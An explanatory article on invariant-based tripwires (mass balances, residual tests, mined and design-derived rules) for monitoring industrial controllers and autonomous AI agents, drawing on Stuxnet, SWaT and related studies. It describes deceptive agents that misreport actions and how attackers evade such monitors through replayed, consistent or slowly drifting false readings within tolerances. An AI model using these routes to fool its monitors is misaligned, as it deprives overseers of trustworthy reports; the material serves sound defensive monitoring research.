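# Physical, temporal and accounting checks as tripwires for autonomous agents

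## What it means to check an agent against physical reality

Physical, temporal and accounting checks monitor a machine or software agent by testing its reports and actions against facts it cannot change. Water that flows into a closed tank has to raise the level. A lorry cannot cover 300 kilometres in ten minutes. The stock in a warehouse has to equal the earlier stock, plus deliveries, minus whatever went out. If the records of an agent's work violate a constraint like these, something is wrong with the agent, the equipment or the records, and a monitor can raise an alarm without first determining whether the agent is trustworthy.

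Such a relation, which must hold among measured quantities whenever a system is working as designed, is called an invariant. A tripwire is a monitor that triggers a fixed response, such as an alarm or a shutdown, when a stated condition fails. An invariant describes the plant without specifying a response, so the same invariant can be used in one tripwire that writes to a log and another that cuts the power.

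Most measurements of how well these checks work come from research on industrial control systems. These are the sensors, controllers and actuators that run a physical process such as water treatment or power supply. An actuator is a device, such as a pump or valve, that changes the process on command. Research on physical monitors around AI agents is much newer.

### The control loop and the agent's place in it

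*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) describes a control system as a loop. A physical process, such as a tank filling with water, has a true state. Sensors measure that state and send readings to a controller. The controller uses the readings to choose a command, such as opening a valve by 10%, and sends it to an actuator. The actuator changes the process, and the sensors measure it again.

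Their notation is worth having, because it shows exactly where things can go wrong. At any moment the physical quantity has the value *z* and the sensor sends the reading *y*. The controller applies its rule *K* to the reading and issues the command *u*. The actuator then produces the physical action *v*. In a healthy loop, leaving aside measurement noise, three equalities hold:

- *y* = *z* (the reading matches the quantity)
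- *u* = *K*(*y*) (the command follows from the reading)
- *v* = *u* (the action matches the command)

The sensor, controller and actuator can each fail independently. Tampering with a sensor makes *y* differ from *z*. A corrupted controller issues commands that its proper rule would not produce, and a corrupted actuator does not do what the controller commands.

A conventional controller is a small program with a fixed rule. In the water treatment plant that Urbina and colleagues used for their experiments, one such rule switches an acid pump on when the pH rises above 7.05 and off when it drops below 6.95. An autonomous agent can replace the controller, receiving the readings and deciding which commands to issue, or it can work from the control room and instruct the conventional controllers. The agent's position makes little difference to a check. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) point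 out in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* that malicious commands from the control centre and from the controller look the same to a monitor that watches readings and commands.

Two things do change when an AI agent replaces a fixed program. The first is that nobody can write down the control rule *K*. The survey describes a monitor that runs a second copy of the control rule and compares its commands with those the controller sent. This works well for a rule about pH 7.05 but much less well for an agent whose decisions come from a trained model, because a second copy of the model would probably share the original's mistakes. Checks based on physics avoid this problem because they test whether the readings follow from the commands, regardless of who chose the commands or why. The second change is that an AI agent produces accounts of its own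 work, in status summaries, logs and answers to questions, and people may come to rely on those accounts instead of the instruments.

AI agents can already operate equipment of this kind. In a test by the consultancy Booz Allen, AI models met every objective in an isolated industrial laboratory and moved physical equipment within minutes, as Townsend reported in October in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026). OT, or operational technology, is the hardware and software that run physical processes. Robert M. Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that plants, power grids and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some operators are exploring AI agents for battery, solar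 and wind farms and for mining. Security agencies from several countries have responded with joint guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

### Quantity, reading and report

A monitor has to distinguish a physical quantity, a sensor's reading of it, and an agent's report of it. For a water tank, the quantity is the actual height of the water, the reading is the number the sensor produces from that height, and the report is the level the agent gives to a person or another program. In everyday speech, "The tank is at 1.2 metres" could refer to any of the three, and all three can differ.

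The gap between reading and report is the easier one to check. If the monitor receives its own copy of the sensor's signal, it can compare the agent's report with the reading without using any physics. If it gets the reading only through the agent, the comparison can't reveal a false report, because both values come from the same source.

The gap between a quantity and its reading is harder to check, because a monitor has access only to readings. It can still compare readings using a law that connects them. Suppose a tank has a floor area of one square metre and an outlet recorded as closed. The inlet meter shows two cubic metres an hour for half an hour, so one cubic metre should have gone in and raised the level by one metre. If the level sensor shows a rise of only 20 centimetres, something is wrong, but the check does not identify the cause. The meter or the level sensor may be faulty,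 the tank may leak, or the outlet may actually be open.

Now suppose that one cubic metre really flowed in, but both instruments read low by the same proportion. The meter shows 0.4 cubic metres an hour and the level sensor again shows a rise of 20 centimetres. The two readings agree, so no alarm sounds, but the tank is 80 centimetres fuller than anyone believes. This kind of check tests whether the readings are consistent, and it can test whether they are true only to the extent that at least one of them is accurate.

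Urbina and colleagues staged two attacks on their room-sized plant, which purifies real water. In the stage that controls acidity, they inserted a device into the plant's network that could alter messages between the controller and the equipment. In the first attack, the device sent the controller a falsely high pH, so the controller kept the acid pump running and the water became steadily more acidic. Below a pH of 5, the acidity would damage the plant's filter membranes, pipes and sensor probes. In the second attack, they left the pH reading alone and corrupted the pump, which kept dosing acid after commands to switch off and sent back messages that it was off.

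A monitor that predicted how the pH should change after each pump command raised an alarm in both cases, although it caught the corrupted pump only with a test that added up deviations over time. It succeeded because each attack left one true signal that contradicted the false one. The false pH reading stayed high even though the pump had been genuinely commanded to add acid for minutes, which should have lowered it. When the pump's status message was false, the true pH reading kept falling when it should have recovered. The results don't show whether the monitor would detect false signals that agreed with each other.

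Consistency checks also do not catch harm that an agent reports accurately. An agent that opens the wrong valve, floods a room and reports the flood passes these checks, because the flood is physically possible and the readings agree with both its commands and its report. Catching this requires a limit on what the plant may do. The survey by Urbina and colleagues includes such a limit, called a safety check, which predicts the future state of the process and raises an alert if, for example, the pressure in a tank is going to exceed its limit. Such limits also rely on readings, so false readings can defeat them too.

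### Stuxnet

The founding case for this field is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in June 2010 that had attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The worm took over the controllers that managed the plant's centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the isotopes of uranium. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), the main technical analysis, describes two attacks, one that raised the pressure in the centrifuges and one that changed the speed of their rotors.

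In the pressure attack, malicious code inside the controller intercepted sensor signals before they reached the legitimate control program. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values from normal operation and replayed them in a loop throughout the attack. The legitimate program kept running on the recorded values. The control room screens showed the plant running normally, and the software's alarm routines did not trigger because they used the same values.

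The extent of the damage Stuxnet did is less certain than how it worked. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant* dates a major problem in one module of the plant to between November 2009 and late January 2010, with at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, directly affected. It also notes that this model of centrifuge broke often in ordinary use. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency put the failure rate at up to ten percent a year. The operators therefore could not have identified sabotage from broken machines alone, and the instruments that might have revealed it were showing recorded readings.

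The sensor signals at Natanz reached the controller intact, but the attackers replaced them there, so the report was normal while the physical quantity was abnormal. Natanz had alarms, but they took their inputs from a device that the attackers controlled. A gauge with its own wire to a separate recorder might have contradicted the screens, and much of the later research is about how to ensure that such a signal exists.

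### What has to stay out of the agent's reach

The controllers at Natanz were compromised agents. An agent is compromised when an outside attacker has altered its inputs, instructions or software. A deceptive agent produces false reports or hides what it does in pursuit of a goal, with no outsider involved. It can be impossible to tell the two apart from a physical check, because a pump that runs while it is reported as off has the same effect on the water in either case.

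An outside attacker and an agent that runs a plant may differ a good deal in what they can reach. The attacker controls whatever they have broken into. The agent starts with the permissions its operators gave it, which could include the right to recalibrate a sensor or edit a log. A check on such an agent is useful only if the agent cannot alter certain parts of the system. These sensors, clocks, records and code make up the trusted base. In their survey, Urbina and colleagues call the matching list of assumptions a trust model and urge researchers to state it openly, because much of the work they cover left it implicit. Their diagrams assume that the detection mechanism is trustworthy even when the controller is not.

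Some operators would struggle to draw up such a list. Lee writes that, after an incident, too many industrial organisations cannot establish what happened, when or why, because they have invested so little in monitoring their operational systems or rely on office IT monitoring that does not cover those systems. Without independent readings, operators have nothing to compare an agent's report with.

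Where the readings exist, physical checks are attractive because an agent can easily change what it says but cannot change the conservation of mass. Network monitoring alone has no comparable fixed reference. According to the survey, an attacker who controls a sensor or a controller can send false values in messages with the right addresses, the right format and the usual timing. Because the traffic looks normal, noticing the false values takes some knowledge of the process.

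The weakness of such a check is that it tests readings, which an agent may be able to change, rather than the physical quantities that the law governs. Engineers had been comparing sensors with models for more than four decades when the survey appeared, but they designed the original methods to find equipment failures and accidents, not deliberate deception. A worn sensor drifts without regard to the check, whereas an adversary who knows about the check can choose false values that fit it. Urbina and colleagues based their evaluation on such an attacker, one who closely imitates the plant's expected behaviour while slowly pushing it towards an unsafe state. They found that this attacker has a harder time hiding a corrupted actuator than a corrupted sensor. A corrupted actuator still has to act on the real process, where uncorrupted sensors can detect the effect, while a corrupted sensor puts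 false values directly into the evidence that the monitor uses.

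## Conservation laws and plant rules written as checks

A check on a water tank needs an equation based on the conservation of mass, readings of the water level, inflow and outflow, and a margin of error.

### The mass balance of a tank

Take a tank with straight sides and floor area *A*. When the water stands at height *h*, the tank holds a volume of *A* × *h*. Water barely compresses, so conserving its mass amounts to conserving its volume, and whatever flows in without flowing out has to raise the level:

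*A* × d*h*/d*t* = inflow − outflow

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the level changes. Sensors send readings at intervals, so a monitor works with the change in level, Δ*h*, over an interval Δ*t* short enough for the flows to stay roughly constant:

Δ*h* = (inflow − outflow) × Δ*t* ÷ *A*

The monitor calculates the right-hand side from the flow meters and compares it with the change in the level sensor's readings. The difference is a residual, the engineering term for any gap between a measured value and a model's prediction. The readings break the rule if the residual's absolute value exceeds a set tolerance.

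Suppose the tank's floor area is 1.5 square metres, the inflow is 2.5 cubic metres an hour and the outflow is 2.0. The tank gains half a cubic metre an hour, or 83 litres in ten minutes, which should raise the level by 5.6 centimetres. If an agent in charge of the tank reports a rise of only 2 centimetres in that time, its report does not account for 53 litres.

Instruments are never exact, so the monitor has to allow for the part of that gap that instrument error could explain. Suppose each flow meter is accurate to within 1% and the level sensor to within 3 millimetres. At worst, the two meters misstate the net flow by 0.045 cubic metres an hour, or half a centimetre of water over ten minutes. The level sensor can be wrong by 3 millimetres at the start and again at the end, adding 0.6 centimetres. The tolerance is therefore 1.1 centimetres, and an honest report would lie between 4.5 and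 6.7 centimetres. A report of 2 centimetres breaks the rule, but one of 5 centimetres would pass even if someone had drawn off 8 litres.

A longer interval makes the check more sensitive but delays the alarm. In an hour, the level in this tank should rise by 33 centimetres. The meters' errors grow with time but the level sensor's do not, so the hourly tolerance is 3.6 centimetres, or 11% of the expected rise, compared with 20% over ten minutes. Real checks can use shorter intervals than this worst case suggests, because a constant error in the level sensor cancels out when the monitor subtracts one reading from the next.

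On a working plant, the combined effect of noise, turbulence and drift is hard to calculate from theory, so engineers set the tolerance from recorded data. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, fit the tank equation to attack-free readings taken every five seconds. They set the tolerance at 1.5 times the residual that only one normal reading in a thousand exceeds. Their equation includes a constant that absorbs unmetered losses and sensor bias. The constant improves the fit, but if the tank was already leaking steadily during the recording, it absorbs that leak too, and the check treats the leak as normal.

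### SWaT and its two kinds of rule

Much of the evidence on such rules comes from Secure Water Treatment, or SWaT, a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It produces about 19 litres of clean water a minute in six stages, which include chemical dosing, fine filtration and reverse osmosis, which forces water through a membrane. Each stage has its own controller, and a server called the historian stores the readings. Researchers recorded the plant during seven days of normal operation and then for four days in which they launched 36 attacks. The recording, released in December 2015, has become a standard test for monitors.

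Adepu and Mathur (2018), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest*, divide SWaT's rules into two kinds. State-agnostic rules, the first kind, hold at all times. Adepu and Mathur wrote one for each tank, based on its mass balance. The rule predicts the tank's level, averages the gap between prediction and reading over several successive moments, and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold found by experiment. Averaging keeps a single noisy reading from setting off the alarm.

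State-dependent rules hold only while the plant is in a given state. For example, the flow meter on the first tank's inlet pipe must show some flow when the inlet valve is open. Valves and pumps take time to switch, so for these rules Nijsse and colleagues leave out readings taken during switching.

Adepu and Mathur demonstrated the sort of attack that the tank rule addresses. They fixed the first tank's level reading at 790 millimetres while the real level fell. Because the controller could not detect the fall, it ran the outlet pump until the pump was running dry and became noisy. Running dry would eventually have damaged the pump. The mass balance can expose this attack because the outflow meter shows water leaving the tank while the reported level stays constant.

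Some state-dependent rules follow from physics, and others from how the designers chose to run the plant. For example, water flows through an open valve regardless of who opened it, but one SWaT rule requires a filter pump to be off when the pressure across the filter exceeds a limit that engineers chose. Rules about operating choices can catch attacks that leave the mass balance intact. At one event, the monitor detected tampering with a chemical dosing pump because the attacker's set points, the target values that the controller works towards, differed from those stored with the rules. Such rules suit a fixed program better than an AI agent that is allowed to choose its own set points, because the agent would break them during ordinary work.

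### Tests on the working plant

In *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System* (2016), Adepu and Mathur derived a single rule, or invariant, from one part of the process and coded it into the controller for that part. They then launched three types of stealthy attack from different plant states, aiming to overflow a tank or reduce the plant's output, and also studied the effect of a power failure. They concluded that even this simple experiment pointed to difficulties in running such a check on an operational plant. A larger set of rules, called Water Defense, later caught 33 of 37 attacks that they had designed themselves.

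Water Defense did less well against outside teams. In 2016 and 2017 the university invited teams from industry and academia to attack SWaT while Water Defense and other monitors were running. The organisers gave the teams technical details of the plant and public papers on the defences a month ahead. They awarded more points for attacks that got past more of the monitors. Some attackers played insiders with physical access, and others played criminals without it.

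In 2016 Adepu and Mathur counted 18 successful attacks, and Water Defense caught 10 of them. Six of the eight attacks it missed did not disturb the treatment process during the observation period. Some of these blanked an operator's screen, which breaks no rule about water. The other two exposed gaps in the rules. In one, an attacker opened a valve that should open only when the plant cleans its filters, and no rule covered the cleaning stage. In the other, an attacker started a backup dosing pump and then shut down the main one, and no rule covered the water's chemistry.

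The 2017 event also compared two places to run the checking code. One copy of the rules ran inside the controllers, as before, where it received readings directly and tested them in every control cycle. But it had to share the controllers' limited computing power, and attackers may be able to reprogram those devices. A second copy ran on a separate computer and took its data from the historian. This left room for more rules but made the check depend on whatever data reached the historian. Of 31 successful attacks, the copy in the controllers caught 21 and the copy using the historian's data caught 24. The difference came from three attacks that falsified the historian's data. The controllers still had true readings, so the checks there did not trigger.

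Both copies missed the same four attacks on the units that connect sensors to controllers. When attackers disconnected the wiring for a few seconds, the controllers kept using the last values they had received. Those old values were consistent with each other, so they broke no rule. Adepu and Mathur think a longer disconnection would probably have set off an alarm. SWaT has another monitor with direct access to the sensors, which the operators at Natanz lacked.

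Over the two events, the copy in the controllers caught 31 of 49 attacks, or 63%, compared with 89% in the researchers' own tests. Adepu and Mathur attribute the drop to the different attacks the teams used. The gap is a good reason to discount detection rates from studies where the same people wrote the rules and chose the attacks.

False alarms are harder to judge. Adepu and Mathur saw none in normal operation after the 2017 event, but the organisers did not record failed attacks during the events, so nobody can tell whether the alarms at those times were false. One of SWaT's valves sometimes opens too slowly, which can also set off an alarm. The researchers do not count this as a false alarm because the valve is misbehaving, even though nobody is attacking it.

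### Rules from the plant's design

Adepu and Mathur derived and coded their rules by hand. They count 42 sensors and actuators in SWaT and estimate that a commercial plant may have hundreds or more, so other researchers have looked for more systematic methods.

*Deriving invariant checkers for critical infrastructure using axiomatic design principles* (Yoong, Palleti and colleagues, 2021) derives rules from the plant's design. Axiomatic design is an engineering method that pairs each thing a system must do with the parts that do it. Analysts start with a list of functional requirements, such as moving water from one stage to another, and split each into narrower ones until every one corresponds to particular sensors or actuators. They then note which other devices those depend on. For instance, the pump that sends raw water to the third stage depends on the level sensors in the tanks at both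 ends and on a valve between them. The analysts use expert knowledge of the process to turn each group of linked devices into a rule. A decision tree, a model that classifies readings through a series of simple tests, then does the checking.

The resulting rules detected 13 attacks on SWaT and on WADI, a companion plant that models a city's water distribution network, without false alarms. Because the analysis can start before construction, it can also reveal weak points while they are cheap to fix. The group's earlier position paper, *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), describes a test attack on the first tank's inlet valve and level sensor. It suggests that the plant override any manual command to open that valve when the reported level is high.

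Thirteen attacks are a small sample, and the method depends on analysts spotting every important dependency. The finished plant may also differ from its drawings, an objection that Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019) raise to design-based rules in general in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*. They add that people find it extremely hard to discover relations that span several subsystems.

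### Rules mined from normal data

Feng and colleagues derive the rules from data. They start with a log of every sensor reading and actuator state, recorded while nobody is attacking the plant. A program first turns the log into statements that are true or false at each moment. For a pump, these are "on" and "off". A sensor can take endless values, so the program divides its readings in two ways. It sorts the changes between successive readings into groups and makes a statement for each group. A tank's level, for example, may rise at one typical rate, fall at another and otherwise stay still. The program also finds the sensor values at which pumps and valves switch, and makes one statement for readings above each value and another for readings below it.

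Next, the program searches for pairs of the form "whenever X holds, Y holds", where X and Y can each combine several statements. If σ(X) is the share of logged moments at which X holds, the condition for a rule is:

σ(X and Y) ÷ σ(X) = 1

A pair therefore qualifies as a candidate rule only if it never failed in the log. If X held at 5,000 moments, for example, Y must also have held at all 5,000, not just 4,999.

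Some candidates will be coincidences, especially those that involve rare events, so the program discards pairs that appeared too seldom. The minimum is lower for rarer statements, so that a pump that runs only 5% of the time can still appear in a rule. The program also drops rules that add nothing to a larger one. It then tries different minimums on more normal data and keeps the setting that yields the most rules within limits on false alarms and computing time.

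WADI has 67 sensors and 36 actuators. Twelve days of its normal data yielded 3,259 rules, with false alarms limited to one reading in 10,000. The design drawings, with help from the operators, had yielded 22 rules. In tests on SWaT and WADI, Feng and colleagues found that the mined rules detected anomalies better than the design-based ones. At the same rate of false alarms, the mined rules also did better than a neural network that predicted each reading.

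The log limits what this method can find. If a plant rarely enters some state, the log may contain too few examples to support a rule about it, or may lack the one example that would have disproved a bad rule. The method also assumes that the log is free of attacks. *Bridging Both Worlds in Semantics and Time* (2023) reports a test of a mined-rule tool built by a different group. The tool caught 89 attacks (74.2%), with 17 false alarms. The paper's own system, BRIDGE, which also considers activity in the software that operators use to supervise the plant, caught 98.3%. BRIDGE's developers ran the comparison, so it may overstate their system's advantage, but they plausibly attribute part of the difference to attacks that satisfy mined rules and still disrupt the plant.

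### Rules learned from altered control programs

A log of normal operation contains no examples of a plant going wrong. Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Mutants*, created such examples by altering the control programs of a simulated SWaT. They trained a classifier to separate the readings produced by the altered programs from those produced by the originals, and used the boundary between the two as the invariant. Readings on the wrong side of the boundary suggest that the plant's control programs have been changed, so an operator can get evidence of tampering without inspecting the software.

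Of the 36 network attacks in the SWaT recording, the researchers reproduced the 15 that the simulator's equations could represent and tested the classifier on them. When an attack pushed a tank's level reading above its highest mark, the classifier detected it with 99.86% accuracy. When an attack lowered the same reading by 1 millimetre a second, the classifier detected it only eventually, and accuracy fell to 56.97%. A mass balance works better against this second attack because the reading drops 5 millimetres in each five-second interval, which doesn't match the flow meter readings. Nijsse and colleagues caught an attack of this form in the SWaT recording with their balance for that tank.

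The method needs a simulator that matches the plant, and the 21 attacks that the simulator could not represent show how hard one is to build. It also needs a control program that researchers can alter piece by piece to produce typical faults, and an agent built on a trained model doesn't have one.

### Rules from plant documents

In *INVARLLM*, Abshari, Shi and colleagues (2024) used language models to derive rules from plants' manuals, diagrams and equipment lists. They prompted each model to list the devices, summarise each process, group devices that might be physically related, and write an equation for each group. The equations leave their coefficients unspecified. In one, for example, the change in the first tank's level equals a multiple of one flow reading plus a multiple of another. Five language models proposed 80 different equations for SWaT and 74 for WADI.

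Language models can produce plausible but wrong equations, so the researchers tested each one on recorded data. They calculated the equation's two sides separately and scored, from 0 to 1, how strongly one depended on the other. A clustering method then divided the scores into a high and a low group, with the boundary for SWaT at about 0.38. The final set had 38 equations for SWaT and 12 for WADI.

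To detect attacks, the system refits each equation to a moving window of 10 to 65 minutes of data. While the plant runs normally, the equation fits about equally well from one window to the next. When an attack begins partway through a window, no single set of coefficients fits the data from both before and after it began, so the error jumps and the system raises an alarm. Refitting also lets the system adjust to slow changes in conditions, such as temperature, which would gradually make an equation with fixed coefficients less accurate.

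On the SWaT recording, Abshari and colleagues report alarms during 29 of the 36 attacks and none that fell wholly outside an attack. The results are much weaker when counted by the second. Only 42.5% of the seconds with an alarm fell within an attack, and the alarms covered only 22.0% of the time under attack. The researchers explain that alarms continue after an attack ends, until the window has moved past it. They also point to one attack that lasted more than nine hours. Once the window lay wholly inside that attack, the equations fitted the manipulated data and the alarms stopped until the attack ended. An operator would have had a warning at the start, but anyone who missed it would have seen hours of apparently normal operation.

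The data test doesn't distinguish physical laws from patterns in a plant's usual operation either. It accepted an equation that makes a chemical reading proportional to a flow rate, which may hold when SWaT runs as usual but isn't a conservation law. It rejected an equation relating a WADI tank's level to two flow meters, with a score of 0.21.

### How many attacks break a rule

Coverage is the share of attacks or faults that break at least one of the relations being checked. It sets a ceiling on what a rule-based monitor can detect, however well the rest of the system works. Two groups measured it on the same plants, with very different results:

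| Study | Recording | Rules | Attacks caught | What counts as caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijsse and colleagues | SWaT | 5 | 12 of 35 | More than 1% of readings during the attack break a rule |
| Nijsse and colleagues | SWaT | 9 | 20 of 35 | As above |
| Abshari and colleagues | SWaT | 38 | 29 of 36 | Any alarm overlaps the attack |
| Nijsse and colleagues | WADI | 7 | 3 of 14 | More than 1% of readings during the attack break a rule |
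| Abshari and colleagues | WADI | 12 | 13 of 15 | Any alarm overlaps the attack |

Geumhwan Cho audited the whole SWaT attack record in *Attack-level failure analysis of invariant-rule-based anomaly detection in industrial control systems* (2026). According to Nijsse and colleagues, Cho found that mined rules flagged between 13 and 16 of the 36 attacks.

The totals differ because the studies count attacks differently. Nijsse and colleagues count each unbroken run of attack-labelled readings as one attack, which gives 35 on SWaT, while others use the 36 attacks that the researchers launched. How a study defines a detected attack matters more. On SWaT, Abshari and colleagues count 29 attacks as detected from 22 bursts of alarms, so some bursts must have overlapped more than one attack, and operators would have received fewer than 29 separate warnings.

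The 12 is probably a better guide than the 20 to performance against unfamiliar attacks, because Nijsse and colleagues loosened their criteria for accepting a rule after seeing what the stricter criteria had missed. The 12 is also close to Cho's range. Nijsse's first five rules missed the longest attack, which drained water through the filter-cleaning system for about ten hours. The looser criteria added four more rules, including a balance that this attack broke in 89% of its readings. The share of attack readings that belong to a caught attack rose from 10% to 82%, mostly because of that one attack.

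The extra rules raised the share of normal readings that broke a rule from 0.21% to 0.36%, or from about 36 to about 62 a day at one reading every five seconds. A live monitor could not sound an alarm for each one and would need some way of combining readings over time.

Attacks escape for two main reasons. The first is missing meters. If the illustrative tank also had an unmetered tap that could draw up to half a cubic metre an hour, the level could rise by anything from nothing to 5.6 centimetres in ten minutes, and the false report of 2 centimetres would pass. WADI has this problem throughout, because part of what its simulated consumers draw is unmetered. Nijsse and colleagues found no reliable mass balance there, which helps to explain why they caught only 3 of 14 attacks.

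The second is normal variation. A tolerance has to be wide enough for everyday noise, so any manipulation that moves the readings by less than the tolerance passes. Between SWaT's normal days and its attack days, the chemical sensors drifted by up to 18 times their usual spread because reagents ran low and probes became dirty. Nijsse and colleagues therefore left those sensors out of their rules, so the water's chemistry goes unchecked. The same gap let the dosing attack through at the 2016 event.

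Coverage also depends on the type of plant. Nijsse and colleagues ran their method on data from a boiler and steam-turbine testbed, where few actuators switched and there were no tanks whose balance could be checked. The method found only three weak balances, and every batch of data passed, including the fabricated ones. Results from water plants are therefore a poor guide to other machinery. An operator can find out in advance whether coverage will be weak by seeing which rules the plant's normal records support.

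### Screening training data with the same rules

Nijsse and colleagues built their rules to screen training data in federated learning rather than to monitor a live plant. Several plants train a shared attack detector by exchanging model updates while keeping their data private, so a compromised plant can train on false data and make the detector accept an attack as normal. The researchers accept a plant's update only if at most 1% of the readings in its training batch break a rule. In tests on SWaT, WADI and a simulated water network, the rules rejected none of 25 honest data sets. On SWaT and the simulated network, they rejected every batch whose fabricated data broke the relations between sensors. When the adversary knew the nine SWaT rules and adjusted replayed attack data to fit them, 38 of 60 false batches still passed. However, the adjustments made the false data less effective, and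 together with the rejections they prevented 78% of the loss in detecting the targeted attacks. With only five rules, rejecting batches brought no significant benefit beyond the effect of the adjustments. The screen also assumes that a plant trains on the batch it submits, which the system does not yet enforce.

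## Comparing each reading with a prediction

A monitor can use a tank's mass balance to predict how far the water should rise, then compare that with the level sensor. The same approach works for quantities that no simple balance covers, such as the acidity of water or the tilt of a drone, as long as the monitor has a model of how they change. The monitor predicts the next reading and calculates the residual, which is the difference between the actual reading and the prediction. It then decides whether the residual is large enough, or has lasted long enough, to justify an alarm.

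### Two kinds of model

Let *y*(*k*) be the sensor's reading at time step *k*, and *ŷ*(*k*) the model's prediction of it. If the monitor has only the sensor's past readings, it can use an autoregressive model, which adds up recent readings with a weight on each:

*ŷ*(*k*+1) = *α*₀ + *α*₁*y*(*k*) + *α*₂*y*(*k*−1) + … + *α*ₙ*y*(*k*−*n*+1)

Here *n* is the number of past readings that the model uses, *α*₁ to *α*ₙ are their weights, and *α*₀ is a constant. Engineers usually choose the weights and constant that minimise the squared residuals on recorded data. With *α*₁ = 2, *α*₂ = −1 and *α*₀ = 0, for example, the model predicts that the latest change will repeat, so if a tank's level has just gone from 500 to 505 millimetres, the prediction is 510.

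This model has no information about commands. If the controller closes the inlet valve at 505 millimetres, the level stays there and the residual is 5 millimetres, although nothing is wrong. A linear state-space model avoids the problem by including the commands:

*x*(*k*+1) = *A* *x*(*k*) + *B* *u*(*k*) + *ε*(*k*)

*y*(*k*) = *C* *x*(*k*) + *D* *u*(*k*) + *e*(*k*)

The state *x* is a list of the quantities that determine what the process does next, some of which may have no sensor. The commands are *u* and the readings are *y*. *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are matrices (grids of numbers). *A* describes how the state changes by itself, *B* how commands change it, and *C* how it affects the readings. *D* describes any immediate effect of a command on a reading and is usually zero, because physical processes take time to respond. The last terms, *ε* and *e*, are random process disturbances and sensor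 noise, respectively, and both average zero.

*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle whose position is measured every tenth of a second. The vehicle's state is its position and speed, and the command is an acceleration. At each step, the position grows by 0.1 times the speed, and the speed grows by 0.1 times the acceleration. Suppose the vehicle is at 20 metres, moving at 5 metres a second, and is commanded to accelerate at 2 metres a second squared. The model predicts positions of 20.5 metres after one step and 21.02 metres after two. A vehicle that ignored the command would be at 21.00 metres after two steps, only 2 centimetres behind the prediction. After one second, it would be 90 centimetres behind.

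No sensor measures the speed in this example, so the monitor has to estimate it. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which corrects the model's previous estimate with each new reading and gives less weight to readings from noisier sensors.

According to the survey by Urbina and colleagues, autoregressive models suit monitors that have only the readings, and state-space models suit monitors that also have the commands. State-space models require more knowledge of the plant, because someone has to work out which commands drive which readings. Urbina and colleagues did not have this information when they recorded the network traffic of a large American water facility with more than 100 controllers, so they used autoregressive models. They fitted these only to the 3.2% of signals that varied continuously, while another 91.5% never changed.

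The choice of model matters more when an AI agent replaces a conventional controller. An autoregressive model fitted to old records partly describes how the old controller behaved, so an agent that ran the plant safely but differently could set off alarms. A state-space model takes commands as inputs, so an unusual command need not produce a residual. However, the monitor must record the commands itself on their way to the actuators, because if it relied on the agent's reports, false reports would corrupt its predictions.

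### Stateless and stateful tests

Write *r*(*k*) for the residual, *y*(*k*) − *ŷ*(*k*). A stateless test looks at each residual alone and raises an alarm if its size reaches a threshold *τ*:

|*r*(*k*)| ≥ *τ*

A stateful test keeps a running score of past residuals. The most common version in this field is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. Its score *S* starts at zero, and at each step the monitor updates it:

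*S*(*k*+1) = max(0, *S*(*k*) + |*r*(*k*)| − *δ*)

For each reading, the monitor adds the size of the residual to a running score *S*, subtracts a constant *δ*, and replaces any negative result with zero. It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*, and resets *S* to zero. Engineers set *δ* above the average residual in normal operation so that noise doesn't push the score steadily upwards.

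Suppose something goes wrong and every residual is 0.3. A stateless test with a threshold of 0.5 never raises an alarm. With *δ* = 0.2, the cumulative score rises by 0.1 at each step. It reaches a threshold of 1 at the tenth step and exceeds it at the eleventh, which raises the alarm.

The stateless test is better at catching a single large jump. One residual of 0.6 crosses its threshold at once but adds only 0.4 to the cumulative score, which then falls if the next residuals are small. This weaker response can be an advantage if the jump was a glitch. The cumulative test also misses residuals that never exceed 0.2, because they add nothing to the score however long they last. The damage an attacker could do within such limits is measured separately, but Urbina and colleagues found that stateful tests allowed less of it at the same level of false alarms. Most of the earlier work they reviewed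 had used stateless tests.

### The pH demonstration

Urbina and colleagues' two attacks on the acidity stage of SWaT show the difference in practice. Their simple model predicted that the pH would fall by 0.1 per time step once the acid pump had been on for 35 steps, and rise by 0.1 per step once it had been off for 20. The delays allow for the time acid takes to affect the reading. They applied both tests to the residuals, setting each threshold to give a false-alarm probability of 0.01.

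Both tests detected the false pH sensor reading, but only the stateful test detected the pump's false "off" status. In the pump case, the gap between the predicted and measured pH was too small at every step to trigger the stateless test, but it persisted, and the stateful test's cumulative score crossed its threshold.

The pump is the closer parallel to an agent that misreports its actions, because the evidence against the pump built up gradually in a reading it did not control.

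### Drones and ground robots

Vehicles are harder to model than tanks because they move in three dimensions and respond to wind and terrain, but their monitors also have more sensors. *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes state-space models of drones and small ground rovers. It calls the fitted equations control invariants because they describe the vehicle's body and its control program together. The equations take the target that the navigation software sets, such as a tilt angle, and predict the angle that the vehicle should reach.

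The researchers started with a template model for each family of vehicle, such as four-rotor drones, and fitted its coefficients to recorded missions. For one drone, the fit settled after about five missions. They then added the check to the vehicle's control program. Within a window of 0.5 to 4.7 seconds, depending on the vehicle, the model runs on its own predictions without correcting them from the sensors. The monitor averages the squared errors and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold. When the window ends, the monitor clears the errors and restarts the model from the vehicle's measured state.

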